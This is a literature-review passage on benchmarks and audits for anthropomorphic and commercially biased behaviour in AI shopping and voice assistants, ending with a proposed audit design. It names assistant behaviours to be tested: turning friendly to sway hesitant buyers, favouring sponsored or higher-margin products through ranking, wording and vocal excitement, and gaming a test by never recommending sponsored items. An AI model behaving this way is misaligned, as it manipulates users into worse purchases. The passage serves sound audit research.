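*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced AnthroBench, a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, that tests language models for 14 human-like behaviours. It uses conversations of several turns because some of these behaviours appear only as a conversation develops. This suits shopping, where an assistant may start with prices and become friendly only after the customer hesitates.

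*AnthroDial* (2026) aims to develop human-likeness in a social agent, and notes that tests such as AnthroBench mainly analyse it. One developer can therefore count a friendly remark as a success while another sees the same remark as a warning sign. Neither approach measures whether the remark leads someone to buy a worse product.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) tests commercial behaviour by auditing recommendations from the AI interfaces that consumers actually use. It notes that most earlier work sent researchers' own questions to models through developer APIs, which can produce different answers from the consumer product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* includes cases where the sponsored product really is the best choice. This is a useful precaution, because otherwise an assistant could get a perfect score by never recommending anything sponsored.

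A test for voice assistants could combine these methods. Auditors could make the same shopping request many times, changing only which pair of headphones is sponsored or has the higher margin, and record the assistant's questions, ranking and wording. They could also measure how the pitch, pace and loudness of each description change. If the assistant sounds more excited about whichever pair earns more, the auditors could play those recordings to shoppers and see whether the acceptance gap narrows.
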